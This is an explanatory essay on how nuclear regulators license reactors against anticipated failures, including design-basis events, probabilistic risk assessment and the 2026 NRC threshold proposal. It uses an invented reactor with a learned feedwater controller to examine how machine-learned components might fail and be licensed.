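# Licensing AI systems against anticipated failures, and what happens when an unanalysed hazard appears

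## What it means to license a system against a list of failures

Licensing is the usual way of controlling machines whose failure could kill many people at once. A company that wants to run a nuclear reactor lists the failures the plant might suffer, calculates the effects of each, and shows a regulator that none would seriously harm the public. The regulator checks the work and grants permission to run. Aircraft makers go through a similar process before an airliner carries passengers. Engineers developed the method for pumps, pipes and valves, which fail in ways they know fairly well. They now want to apply it to software that learned its behaviour from data, but it is much harder to say beforehand what a failure of such software would look like.

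### The basic terms, with an invented reactor

Nuclear regulators have defined the concepts most exactly, and an invented plant makes their definitions easier to follow. Heat from the plant's small reactor boils water in a steam generator, and the steam drives a turbine. Pumps supply fresh water, called feedwater, to replace what boils off. A *learned component*, meaning a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules, reads the plant's temperatures, pressures and water levels and sets the feedwater flow. Too little feedwater makes the reactor overheat, while too much makes it run too cold, which in this type of reactor raises the power. A separate conventional system, with its own sensors and no learned parts, drops the control rods to stop the chain reaction as soon as a reading crosses a fixed threshold.

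A *hazard* is a source of possible harm. The fuel in the invented reactor is a hazard because it keeps giving off heat after the chain reaction stops and will melt if nothing carries that heat away. *Design Basis Analysis* (2022), a guide for inspectors at Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), uses the word slightly differently, mostly for events such as a fire, flood or earthquake that threaten a plant directly.

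An *initiating event* is the first failure or disturbance in a sequence that could end in harm. In the invented plant, for example, the learned component might wrongly close the feedwater valve while the reactor runs at full power.

*Safety analysis* is the calculation of what follows from each initiating event. For the closed valve, engineers would calculate how fast the water level in the steam generator falls and whether the rods drop before the fuel gets too hot. They deliberately make these calculations pessimistic. Under ONR's guide, the analyst assumes that the protective equipment works, but with the most damaging single failure within it, and does not count on any help from ordinary equipment. Jones, Moscrop and colleagues add in *Lessons Learnt from the UK Generic Design Assessment Process* that the calculation should start from the worst state that the operating rules permit, with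 the worst permitted set of equipment out for maintenance. Because of this pessimism, one severe case can cover a range of milder ones, possibly including some that nobody wrote down.

The *design basis* is the set of conditions and events that a system must be designed to withstand without exceeding set limits. The invented plant's design basis would include a complete loss of feedwater at full power and a limit on how hot the fuel may get. In its glossary, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines a *design-basis accident* as a postulated accident that a plant must withstand without losing the equipment that protects the public. It uses *beyond design-basis accidents* for sequences that are possible but that designers did not fully consider because they judged them too unlikely. Analysts still study these sequences to learn what a design can withstand. An *unanalysed condition*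 is a state of the plant that the safety analysis does not cover, often because nobody had thought of it.

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The operator of the invented plant might argue that no output of the learned component can damage the fuel, because the shutdown system always acts first, and attach the supporting calculations and test records. In Britain the safety case must also state the conditions and limits under which the argument holds. According to ONR's guide, the assumptions in an analysis are valid only if the plant is built and run to match them, so those limits become binding operating rules.

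The *licence* is the legal permission to build or run the plant, with conditions attached. A licence for the invented reactor might allow it to run only while the shutdown system is connected and in good working order. One of the standard British licence conditions requires something close to this for safety equipment in general. Another condition requires the operator to review the safety case periodically, since plants age and operators modify them or use them in ways the designers never considered.

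### Three ways of regulating

Reactors and aircraft need approval before use. A recent example is the permit to build four Xe-100 reactors, a gas-cooled design by X-energy, at a Dow chemical site in Texas. The NRC issued it on 9 November 2026, according to Centrum.cz's *AI má obrovský hlad po elektřině. Řešením mají být malé jaderné reaktory*, and running the reactors will require a further approval. In TechRadar's *US regulators authorize four modular reactors at an industrial site*, Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists complained that the NRC had been able to issue the permit only by putting off critical safety questions. His concerns include the lack of a conventional containment building and how heavily the safety argument relies on the fuel staying intact. The NRC concluded that construction could go ahead under set conditions. Granting a construction permit settles fewer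 questions about how a reactor might fail than granting an operating licence does.

The British experience suggests that it helps to have a regulator read the list in advance. Jones and colleagues, who all worked at ONR, describe its reviews of mature reactor designs from large, experienced international vendors. The vendors tended to build their lists from the most extreme failure of each plant system, and the reviewers judged the results not comprehensive enough. The lists often left out faults during shutdown and faults in the pools that hold spent fuel. They also often left out software faults that make the control or protection computers act when they should not, in several duplicate channels at once. In some cases the review led to a hard-wired backup for a computer-based protection system. Some of these gaps probably reflect stricter British expectations more than anything the vendors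 overlooked, but the reviewers still found whole classes of fault that the vendors had not analysed to that standard.

American cars are sold under *self-certification*, which means the manufacturer itself certifies that a model meets the federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can test cars afterwards and can order a recall if it finds a safety defect, even in a car that meets every standard. This approach relies heavily on experience with cars already on the road. That is reasonable when one failure hurts a few people and there are enough cars for defects to show up early, but it would be a bad way to license reactors, because the first sign of a defect might be a disaster.

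Most laws on *general-purpose AI models*, which have many uses that their developers did not specify, require developers to publish information and notify authorities. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to notify the European Commission, assess and reduce severe risks, and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. Neither law requires developers to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model.

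Each regime would treat the feedwater component differently. With approval before use, the operator has to justify the component before it moves a valve. With self-certification, the operator certifies the component itself, installs it, and removes it if it turns out to be defective. With duties to publish and notify, the operator publishes a document explaining how it looked for dangers, switches the component on, and tells the authorities if something serious happens.

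The American rules for reactors are changing. A presidential order of May 2025 required the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations, as National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* explains, and on 3 November 2026 the agency published new rules for contested licensing hearings. Those rules set deadlines and procedures but do not change which accidents a plant must withstand, though other parts of the revision might.

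### Where the design basis came from

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both promoting a civilian nuclear industry and protecting the public from it. There were hardly any accidents to learn from, so, according to a LessWrong review of Thomas Wellock's history *Safe Enough?*, officials imagined the worst accident that might realistically happen to a reactor and made designers prove that it would not harm the public.

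The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes an early attempt to judge reactor safety by probability. In 1950, the committee that oversaw the safety of the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington state, worried about an explosive runaway. It noted that other technologies already used probabilities, and proof that the chance was one in a million would have settled its concerns. General Electric, the contractor at Hanford, tried to make such estimates, but scarce data and unforeseen mishaps made them unreliable. Regulators relied instead on imagined accidents and cautious design, with several layers of protection in case the caution was not enough.

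The worst realistic accident came to be called the *maximum credible accident*. An NRC document on reactor siting defines it as the accident that would expose the surrounding public to at least as much radiation as any other credible accident in the plant's lifetime. Analysts generally assumed that much of the core melted and released radioactive material into the containment, the sealed building around the reactor, but that the building held and leaked only at its design rate. *The Commercial Demand is Born*, a history of the early siting rules, describes how analysts started with the amount of radioactive material in the core, calculated how the weather would spread what escaped, and worked out the dose to people at each distance. The results determined the size of an inner zone with no residents and an outer zone with few.

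This test was severe in assuming that the core melted, but lenient in assuming that the building around it held. It also covered only "credible" accidents, and the word had no numerical threshold, so the people doing the analysis left out any accident that seemed incredible to them.

Siting rules determine where a reactor may stand but cover little about how to build it, so in 1971 the AEC adopted General Design Criteria that set fixed minimum requirements. The current text, which CustomsMobile reproduces, requires every applicant for a construction permit to state the plant's principal design criteria, which cover the design, construction, testing and performance of the parts important to safety.

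The British engineer F. R. Farmer had already challenged the idea of credibility in 1967, arguing that no logical line divides credible accidents from incredible ones. He proposed that regulators look at the whole range of accidents and weigh each by its likelihood and the radioactivity it would release. The NRC took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975 and that year published the Reactor Safety Study, the first full attempt to do this. The method became known as *probabilistic risk assessment*.

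Its core is a multiplication. Suppose that the invented plant loses its feedwater once in ten years, and that the shutdown system fails once in every 10,000 times it has to act. The frequency of both together is

0.1 per year × 0.0001 = 0.00001 per year,

or once in 100,000 years. An analyst does this for thousands of sequences and adds up the ones that end in a damaged core. The multiplication is only valid if the two failures are independent, and a shared cause such as a flood or a common power supply can make the true figure far worse.

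In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a valve stuck open, operators misread their instruments and cut back the cooling water, and about half the core melted. None of the individual failures was exotic. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement* (2021) treats the accident as the main influence on the development of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) up to 1995, when the NRC adopted a formal policy on its use. The NRC now counts PRA among its staff's most powerful tools. Regulators still kept the design basis and used PRA alongside it.

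Farmer's approach dealt with the arbitrary line between credible and incredible events, but it still needed a list. An analyst can only multiply frequencies for initiating events that someone has identified, so an event nobody thought of adds nothing to the total, as if its probability were zero.

### What AI does in nuclear plants now

No American power reactor is known to have anything like the invented feedwater component, but plants do have a lot of software for handling documents. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes an October 2026 *IEEE Spectrum* report that nearly all of the 94 US power reactors had been offered AI tools that year and that most had accepted. One supplier, Nuclearn, sells tools that search plant records, speed up regulatory paperwork and find how staff solved similar problems in the past. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new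 AI tool* (2026) reports that another supplier, Atomic Canyon, launched an assistant called NIVA in August, developed with three industry bodies. According to *Spectrum*, both companies' language models give their output to humans and are kept well away from plant operations.

That is true of those two products, but the boundary is less clear for other tools. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Atomic Canyon plans to pilot a troubleshooting assistant later in 2026 that would suggest what might be wrong with a piece of equipment and guide engineers through the diagnosis. An engineer would still check the advice against plant records before touching anything. Nuclear News' *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission* mentions that Constellation and Southern Nuclear, two large reactor operators, have worked on a tool that forecasts thermal limits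 in boiling-water reactors. Thermal limits govern how hard operators may run the fuel. A wrong forecast would not move a control rod, but it could mislead the people who plan how to run the core.

People also use AI to help write the safety documents. FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* reported that, in a US Department of Energy test, a team used AI to turn a safety analysis into a 208-page licence application in a day, which normally takes a team four to six weeks. At the end of October 2026, Cowboy State Daily's *Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?* quoted Bill Gates, founder of the reactor company TerraPower, saying that the company uses AI to check its designs and help with its NRC permits. Jackson Harter, a scientist at Idaho National Laboratory who uses AI to draft safety documents, told the paper that it gets an expert perhaps 70 to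 90% of the way and that the expert remains responsible. If a drafting tool leaves out a failure and the expert doesn't notice, the list of failures will be incomplete, which can happen even at a plant that doesn't run any AI.

The nearest real counterpart to the invented plant is a small research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) announced in July that a team had adjusted the reactor's power from Idaho, with nobody moving the rods by hand on site. The researchers began with an ordinary digital control loop, then made it more autonomous with a model trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which software improves by trial and error against a score. The system sent instructions to one auxiliary control rod and smoothed out small changes in power. The reactor's own safety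 controls could override it throughout, as in the invented plant. The announcement reports steady running but describes no trial in which the team fed the model bad readings or let it give a dangerous instruction. It is therefore evidence that a learned controller can do the job when nothing goes wrong, but little evidence about how it fails.

Caroline Carusone, the NRC's chief AI officer, said in September 2026 that the agency does not have to decide whether AI is good or bad but must understand what an AI system does and "how it could fail", according to FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*. The hypothetical feedwater component could shut the valve or open it too far, and engineers can readily analyse both failures. It might also fail in a less obvious way, such as by making the flow swing slowly up and down in a pattern that never trips a threshold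 but wears out a pipe. If that pattern was on the list, the licence rests on a calculation that the plant survives it. If it was not, the plant may still be safe because the shutdown system responds to a low water level whatever the cause, or it may be safe only by luck. It is then unclear what the approval proves about that failure.

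## How nuclear regulators decide which accidents a plant must withstand

Edward Teller, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission's first reactor safety committee in the late 1940s, recalled that it asked each designer to imagine the worst possible accident and add equipment to prevent it. The members then tried to think of a plausible accident that was worse, and if they could, they judged the designer's analysis inadequate. Clifford Beck wrote for the Commission in 1959 that nobody could define a "credible" accident objectively and that it was "never entirely assured that all potential accidents have been examined". He still thought that searching for worse accidents often made plants safer. Both accounts appear in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Technology-Inclusive Identification of Licensing Events for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), its staff's guide to how applicants should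 identify accidents today.

Regulators introduced standard lists of accidents after Teller's method and before today's. In 1966 the AEC published example accidents for applicants to address, and in 1975 the NRC issued a much fuller Standard Review Plan for light-water reactors, the ordinary water-cooled type. Standard lists made reviews faster and more consistent, but they suit new designs badly because a reactor cooled by molten salt or helium can fail in ways that a water-cooled one cannot. From 2019 onwards, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), an expert panel that advises the NRC, pressed the agency to make designers search for possible accidents without a list. The NRC's staff took the advice and now recommend starting from a blank sheet of paper, on the grounds that people who start from a list check which entries apply to their plant and forget to look for what is missing.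 Applicants can use another method if they can justify it, since the NRC's regulatory guides are not binding.

### Searching for the first failure

The search begins with a team of at least three people who together should know the plant's design, its operation, reactor physics and the search methods. They first list everything on the site that holds a significant amount of radioactive material, including the core, spent fuel, waste systems and, in a molten-salt reactor, the equipment that processes the liquid fuel. They do this for every state the plant can be in, including refuelling and forced shutdowns, which British reviewers often found missing from vendors' lists. For each source they record the barriers between it and the outside air, and the *safety functions* that prevent a release, such as stopping the chain reaction and removing heat. They also set a minimum performance for each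 function, which in the invented plant might be that one of two backup pumps delivers water within ten minutes.

The team can find initiating events by working upwards from the plant's parts. In a failure modes and effects analysis, engineers ask how each component could fail and trace the effect on the plant. In a hazard and operability study, which is widely used in the chemical industry, they apply guide words such as "no" and "more" to each flow. For the invented plant's feedwater pipe, "no flow" leads them to the wrongly closed valve and "more flow" to the overcooled reactor. The team can also work downwards with a master logic diagram, which starts with an unwanted outcome and splits it into possible causes until every branch ends in an individual failure. NRC staff suggest combining methods, especially for designs with little operating experience.

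The slow swing in feedwater flow that the learned component might cause is a fair test of these methods. The guide words "no", "less", "more" and "reverse" don't lead to it directly, so someone in the study would have to ask how the flow changes over time. A team working back from a broken pipe to its causes might reach it through metal fatigue, provided somebody asked what could shake the pipe for months. The methods make the discovery more likely, but they still depend on someone thinking of the right question.

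The team consults the old lists only after finishing its own search. It checks that its list includes every relevant event from operating experience, and looks at earlier analyses of other designs. Later, it compares the finished set of accidents with those for similar plants and justifies any differences. An independent reviewer then checks the work. The team may drop an initiating event from further study if it gives a technical reason that allows for uncertainty. This step probably needs the closest scrutiny, because the later calculations exclude any event dropped here.

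The NRC's reviewers are another check, as Teller's committee was, and they need enough experience to notice what an applicant has missed. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told a congressional hearing in May 2026 that the agency had lost some of its most senior and experienced people, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.

### From the first failure to a dose

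An initiating event causes harm only if the plant fails to respond properly. The team therefore groups initiating events that need the same response and works out every way the response could go for each group. It usually does this with an *event tree*, a diagram that branches at each safety function according to whether that function works. Each path through the tree is an *event sequence*, which ends in either a safe, stable state or a release of radioactive material.

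Suppose that the valve in the invented plant wrongly closes once in ten years, that the shutdown system fails to drop the rods once in 1,000 demands, and that the backup pumps fail to start once in 100. (The earlier calculation for this plant assumed a better shutdown system, which failed once in 10,000.) Multiplying along each path gives four sequences:

| Do the rods drop? | Do the backup pumps start? | Frequency per year | Result |
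|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | about 0.1 | Safe shutdown |
| Yes | No | about 0.001 | Fuel overheats unless operators find water elsewhere |
| No | Yes | 0.000099 | Pressure surges and some fuel may fail |
| No | No | 0.000001 | Severe fuel damage |

For the sequences that end in a release, analysts estimate the dose to someone at the edge of the site. The method is similar to the early siting calculations, except that analysts work out for each sequence how much radioactive material leaves the fuel and how much the remaining barriers hold back.

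A real plant has thousands of such paths, too many to examine each in full detail. The team sorts them into categories and picks *limiting cases* from each, which are the scenarios that demand the most from the safety equipment. It may combine several initiating events into one artificial accident that is worse than any of them. Under the NRC staff's procedure, every path must go into a category so that none is left out.

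### Sorting by frequency

The categories depend on which set of rules the applicant chooses. For reactors that don't use ordinary water as coolant, the NRC accepts a voluntary method from the nuclear industry's Licensing Modernization Project (LMP). The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, published an early edition of the method as *Risk-Informed Performance-Based Technology Inclusive Guidance for Advanced Reactor Licensing Basis Development* (2019).

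The LMP sorts whole sequences by their expected frequency at a plant. *Anticipated operational occurrences* happen at least once in 100 years. *Design-basis events* happen between once in 100 and once in 10,000 years, and *beyond-design-basis events* are rarer still, down to a cutoff of once in 2 million years. At the invented plant, the closure of a single valve can lead to sequences in all three bands. If everything works, the sequence is an anticipated operational occurrence. If the pumps fail, it is a design-basis event. If the rods stick, it happens about once in 10,100 years, which puts it just outside the design basis. If the valve closed once in nine years instead of once in ten, a difference no engineer could detect from experience at one plant, the sequence with the rods stuck would fall inside the design basis.

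The LMP also sets a dose target that loosens as sequences get rarer. At the edge of the site, the target is 1 rem for a sequence expected once in 100 years, 25 rem at once in 10,000 years, and 750 rem at the cutoff. (A rem is a unit of radiation dose, and an average American receives about 0.6 a year from all sources.) Multiplying each frequency by its dose shows how the target treats large accidents:

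0.01 × 1 = 0.01 rem per year

0.0001 × 25 = 0.0025 rem per year

0.0000005 × 750 = 0.000375 rem per year

The permitted risk falls by a factor of about 27 from the first line to the last, so the method is much stricter about rare large releases than about frequent small ones. This is close to what Farmer proposed in 1967.

In the LMP, a design-basis event is a realistic sequence in which ordinary equipment may help. Analysts then turn the event into a *design-basis accident* by recalculating it on the assumption that only *safety-related* equipment responds. This equipment has to meet stricter standards for quality, testing, and surviving the heat and steam of an accident.

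The categories matter in large part because they affect cost. The design-basis events determine which equipment must be safety-related, and safety-related equipment costs far more than ordinary equipment. Moving an event out of the design basis may therefore let the designer buy a cheaper pump, for example.

Splitting an accident sequence into narrower ones can also take it out of the design basis. A sequence expected twice in 10,000 years falls within the design basis, but an analyst could split it into three slightly different sequences, each expected less than once in 10,000 years, and all three would fall outside. The LMP counters this by grouping similar sequences into families before comparing them with the frequency bands, and by setting limits on the plant's total risk.

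### What Part 53 requires

Applicants can also use 10 CFR Part 53, a set of NRC regulations that took effect on 29 April 2026 and covers any reactor technology. The older licensing routes in Parts 50 and 52 remain open (Morgan Lewis, *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors*, 2026).

An applicant under Part 53 must identify and analyse a set of *licensing-basis events* that covers equipment failures, human errors and hazards from inside and outside the plant. The set must include anticipated, unlikely and very unlikely event sequences, plus at least one design-basis accident. The analysis must confirm that the plant's equipment and operating programmes are good enough, and it determines what each piece of equipment and each member of staff must be able to do.

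The dose limit for design-basis accidents is 25 rem, about 40 years of an average American's exposure. The NRC has used the same figure for decades under its older rules, which apply it to someone at the site boundary during the worst two hours of the release and to someone further out for as long as the cloud takes to pass. The NRC uses the figure to compare designs and has never presented it as an acceptable dose for the public. Sequences other than design-basis accidents have their own safety criteria.

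The routes differ in how much probabilistic analysis they require. According to a comparison by NRC staff, Part 52 requires a probabilistic risk assessment, and Part 53 requires either that or another systematic evaluation of risk. Part 50 requires neither for a construction permit, although an applicant who chooses the LMP needs a probabilistic assessment in practice. The boundary of the design basis has therefore depended more on the standard list and on judgement under Part 50 than under the other routes. Part 50 is one of the two routes that the NRC now wants to change.

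### The 2026 proposal for fixed thresholds

Part 50 defines safety-related equipment by reference to design-basis events, but its main list of definitions doesn't define those events. Reviewers have filled this gap with the accidents in the Standard Review Plan. In its proposed rule *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, the NRC argues that this approach worked for large light-water reactors but leaves makers of newer designs unsure which equipment needs special treatment, and may force them to analyse unrealistic accidents. The May 2025 presidential order told the NRC to adopt "determinate and data-backed thresholds" where feasible.

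The proposal would add definitions of "design basis event" and "beyond design basis event" to Part 50. The numbers are in a separate draft guide, DG-1454, which ACRS's *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) describes. They differ from the LMP's in what they count as well as in where they draw the lines:

| | LMP | Draft guide DG-1454 |
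|---|---|---|
| What the analyst counts | Whole event sequences, per plant-year | Initiating events, per reactor-year |
| Anticipated occurrences | 1 in 100 or more | Part of the design-basis events |
| Design-basis events | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 or more |
| Beyond-design-basis events | 5 in 10 million to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000 |
| Rarer events | Below the cutoff | "Non-credible" |

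Applicants would keep using the traditional pessimistic methods for design-basis events. For beyond-design-basis events, they could assume realistic conditions and count on ordinary equipment unless the initiating event disables it. They would still have to examine the main uncertainties, show that several layers of protection remain, and look for *cliff-edge effects*, where slightly worse conditions lead to a much worse outcome. Non-credible events would get no regulatory treatment unless another regulation covers them.

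Experience with accidents missing from the original lists led to two such regulations. One covers *station blackout*, the loss of all alternating-current power. The other covers an *anticipated transient without scram*, a fairly common disturbance after which the control rods fail to drop. At the Salem plant in New Jersey, the automatic shutdown system failed twice in February 1983, and operators had to shut the reactor down by hand. NRC staff at first considered adding events of this kind to the design basis, but decided against it because plants had handled them adequately with less demanding requirements, and the new category would let staff treat other rare events the same way. They acknowledge that some events now under consideration could drop out altogether.

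The same proposal would remove the explicit requirement to evaluate what happens if a control rod is ejected from the core or drops out of it, which can cause a sudden surge of power. Applicants could propose a different accident for testing the equipment that controls the chain reaction.

NRC chairman Ho Nieh said that the whole package, which also covers siting, quality assurance and changes to existing plants, "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism", according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). The agency estimates that the package would save the industry and the NRC $1.86 billion. The best argument for the thresholds is probably that the gap in the definitions is real. Two reviewers can disagree indefinitely about whether an accident is credible, but they could at least look for evidence on whether it happens more than once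 in 10,000 years.

ACRS members called the approach viable and welcomed the discipline it would bring, but they had several reservations. They suggested adding limits on consequences within each category, because under a frequency threshold alone, a small leak and a ruined containment fall into the same category if the events that start them are equally rare. They also warned that the NRC would be using "design basis event" in two senses, since the term includes anticipated occurrences in the draft guide but not in the LMP.

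The committee's most substantial objection was to the draft guide's claim that any plant complying with Part 50 or 52 automatically has enough layers of protection. It accepted this for large light-water reactors, the type for which the NRC wrote Part 50. But it saw no obvious reason to believe this for a reactor with an unfamiliar coolant and little operating history, because the rules on blackout and failed shutdown reflect the weaknesses of water-cooled plants. It suggested guidance on when such a reactor needs a separate assessment.

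Whether regulators count whole accident sequences or only initiating events also affects which accidents a plant must withstand. NRC staff chose initiating events because calculating the frequency of whole sequences usually takes a full risk assessment, which Part 50 doesn't require. That saves work, but an event's category no longer reflects how well the plant responds to it. The result can also depend on whether frequency is measured per reactor or per plant. At a plant with four identical reactors, like the one Dow plans in Texas, an event that strikes each reactor independently 5 times in 100,000 years strikes the plant 20 times in the same period. That event is within the design basis if its frequency is measured per plant, but not if it is measured per reactor.

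Data may offer only limited support for the thresholds. Under the draft guide, analysts compare the threshold with the upper 95% confidence bound on an event's frequency, which is sensibly cautious. If an event occurs at random at a constant rate and has never occurred in *T* years of operation, that bound is roughly 3/*T*. Showing from experience alone that the frequency is below 1 in 10,000 per year would therefore take about 30,000 reactor-years without an occurrence, but all the world's power reactors together have run for only about 20,000. The lower threshold of one in a million would require three million. In practice, analysts combine data on individual parts or extrapolate from records of floods and earthquakes, so their estimates can be no more reliable than the models they use.

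The caution at least errs on the side of safety. If an applicant's best estimate of an event's frequency is once in 100,000 years but the upper bound is once in 1,000, the event stays in the design basis until the applicant learns more.

The rule was still not final in late November. The NRC published the proposal on 16 July 2026 and took comments until 31 August. In slides for a public meeting that August, it estimated that the final version would come out in December 2026. Miranda McGuire of the Nuclear Innovation Alliance wrote that the group had asked the NRC to keep guardrails in place and to make sure the proposal did not contradict the other rules the agency is rewriting. ACRS members had also worried that the NRC was changing so much, so quickly, that the rules might contradict each other. The new definitions would be mandatory for applications submitted at least 180 days after a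 final rule took effect, and existing plants could choose to adopt them.

### Design extension conditions and practical elimination

Outside the United States, regulators often have different terms for accidents beyond the design basis. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose safety standards many countries build into their own rules, calls them *design extension conditions* if designers must account for them. These accidents are more severe than design-basis accidents or involve more failures at once. The plant must still keep radioactive releases within acceptable limits, but analysts can use realistic methods to show this, much as they could for beyond-design-basis events under the American draft guide. The IAEA separates conditions in which the fuel stays largely intact from those in which the core melts.

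A plant designed to withstand a core melt needs equipment for an accident that the rest of its design aims to prevent. The EPR, a large European pressurised-water reactor, has a chamber beneath the reactor vessel where molten core material can spread out and cool. An American analyst might study the same accident and conclude that the risk was low enough without such a chamber. That conclusion is harder to justify under the IAEA's category of "design extension conditions", because the plant's design must account for every accident in that category.

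Some accidents are so severe that no equipment could reliably contain them, such as a large reactor vessel bursting or the core melting while the containment is open. The IAEA asks for *practical elimination* of accidents like these, which could lead to an early or large release of radioactive material. A designer can claim practical elimination by showing either that the accident is physically impossible or, with a high level of confidence, that it is extremely unlikely.

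Under IAEA guidance, a low calculated frequency is not enough to support the second claim. For a reactor vessel, the designer would also cite the choice of steel, the checks during manufacture and the inspections over the vessel's life. This test for setting an accident aside is stricter than the one-in-a-million threshold in the draft American guide, although that guide also has qualitative criteria. The IAEA also starts from the size of the release, which partly provides the limits on consequences that ACRS members found missing.

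### The feedwater component at the boundary

All of these methods need a frequency at some point, and for a learned component there may be no trustworthy figure. Suppose that the designers of the invented plant can say only that the component will give a dangerous output, such as wrongly closing the valve, somewhere between once a century and once a year. The shutdown system still fails once in 1,000 demands. The frequency of both together then lies between

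0.01 per year × 0.001 = 0.00001 per year

and

1 per year × 0.001 = 0.001 per year,

or between once in 100,000 years and once in 1,000 years. The LMP's boundary, at once in 10,000, is exactly in the middle of this range on a logarithmic scale.

The LMP classifies a sequence by its mean frequency, and analysts examine it on both sides of a boundary if the uncertainty crosses one. To calculate a mean, they need to assume how likely each value in the range is. Risk analysts often use a curve that is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale. If they fit it with 5% of the probability beyond each end of the range, the component's mean rate is about 0.27 dangerous outputs a year, and the sequence has a frequency of about 2.7 in 10,000 years. If they treat every rate from 0.01 to 1 as equally likely, the sequence's frequency is about 5 in 10,000 years. Both results put the sequence inside the design basis,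 because the high values pull the mean up. Neither assumption is based on evidence about the component.

Whether the sequence counts as a design-basis event depends on a number that nobody has measured, and the classification affects what the designer has to install. If it is a design-basis event, it has to meet the tighter dose target, and the designer needs safety-related equipment that still works when the shutdown system has failed, which could mean a second shutdown system. If it is a beyond-design-basis event, the designer could rely on ordinary equipment and a realistic calculation, and might be able to leave out the second system.

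If the second system were truly independent and failed once in 100 demands, adding it would lower the range to between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100,000 per year. The whole range would then be below the design basis, though it would straddle the LMP's lower cutoff.

Under the draft American guide, the same uncertainty matters less. The initiating event is the wrongly closed valve, which even at once a century is 100 times more frequent than the threshold, so it belongs in the design basis wherever in the range the true rate lies. The operator must show, using pessimistic methods, that safety-related equipment can cope with it. The separate rule on failed shutdowns covers the case where the control rods fail to drop, and for pressurised-water reactors it requires specific backup equipment whatever the calculated frequency. For this component, counting initiating events is arguably the safer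 choice. The rule on failed shutdowns was written for water-cooled plants, however, so this approach would be less reassuring for an unfamiliar type of reactor, for the reason ACRS members gave.

Running the component would narrow the range only slowly. Three years without a dangerous output would support the claim that the rate is below once a year. Supporting a rate below once a century would take about 300 years of running, or three years at 100 identical plants. Retraining the component during that time would cast doubt on the earlier record.

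The designers could also make the rate matter less by fitting a mechanical stop that keeps the valve open enough for the flow the reactor needs, however often the learned component commands it to close. This is the same kind of argument as practical elimination by physical impossibility, applied to one cause of an accident, and it requires no knowledge of how the component works. The stop would not prevent the slow swing in flow that wears out a pipe, because that can happen without the valve ever reaching the stop.

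## How learned components fail, and whether nuclear rules cover it

A mechanical valve usually fails because it has worn out or something has jammed it. If operators test a thousand valves of one type every month and count how many stick, the failure rate should hold reasonably well for the next valve of that type in similar service. A valve that sticks once may move on the second attempt.

A learned component doesn't wear out. Once its developers have finished training it and stopped changing it, it generally gives the same output whenever it receives the same input. Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, therefore argues that engineers can in many ways treat such a component as ordinary software. If some input leads to a wrong answer, it will lead to the same wrong answer every time, and repeating last month's tests will reveal nothing new. (Large language models are less predictable,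 because they usually choose their words partly at random. Some other systems keep learning while in service.)

Suppose that the feedwater component in the invented plant wrongly closes the valve whenever the reactor is at high power and the feedwater is unusually cold. Power plants heat their feedwater before it reaches the steam generator, so this combination arises only when a heater fails. If heaters fail once in 50 years at one plant and twice a year at another, the frequency of wrong closures is

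0.02 heater failures per year × 1 = 0.02 per year

at the plant with reliable heaters and

2 heater failures per year × 1 = 2 per year

at the other. The 1 is the probability that the component closes the valve when a heater fails. Both plants run identical software, but its failure rate differs by a factor of 100 because of the heaters.

Experience with a learned component at one plant is therefore weaker evidence about another plant than experience with a valve would be. Supporting a failure rate below once a century takes three trouble-free years at 100 plants, and those years would count only for plants that give the component a similar mix of inputs. If all 100 had new heaters, their record would provide very little evidence about a plant with old ones.

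Accuracy scores are even less useful. Bye notes that AI engineers may be content with 94% correct answers, whereas nuclear process control needs failure rates of around one in a million. Even a component that was wrong only once in a million outputs might not be good enough. If it issued a command every second, about 32 of its 31.5 million commands a year would be wrong, and the accuracy score would not show when those errors occurred. If they were scattered over the year, the valve would hardly have time to move before the next correct command. If they came one after another during a single heater failure, they would drive the valve shut for half a minute.

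### The failures an applicant would have to postulate

To license the feedwater component, an applicant would have to add its possible failures to the list of initiating events. The most obvious is a wrong output for an input unlike anything in the training data. Plants run normally almost all the time, so their records contain few examples of the emergencies in which a wrong output would matter most. Developers can add simulated accidents, but the component then learns how the simulator behaves, which may not be how the plant behaves. Moving a component to a new location can also expose it to unfamiliar inputs. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2024) gives the example of a vision system trained to spot fires in an auxiliary building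 and then installed in a room full of safety equipment, where conditions could be quite different.

Familiar inputs can cause failures too. *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), a study for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, illustrates how even thorough testing can miss defects that lie between the test cases. Engineers who test a pipe at two pressures can usually assume it will hold at a pressure in between, but they can't assume the same of a neural network. They also can't test every input. If a network reads 20 sensors and each has only ten possible values, there are 10²⁰ combinations, and checking a billion of them every second would take more than 3,000 years. Many of these combinations are physically impossible, but a faulty sensor can still produce some of them.

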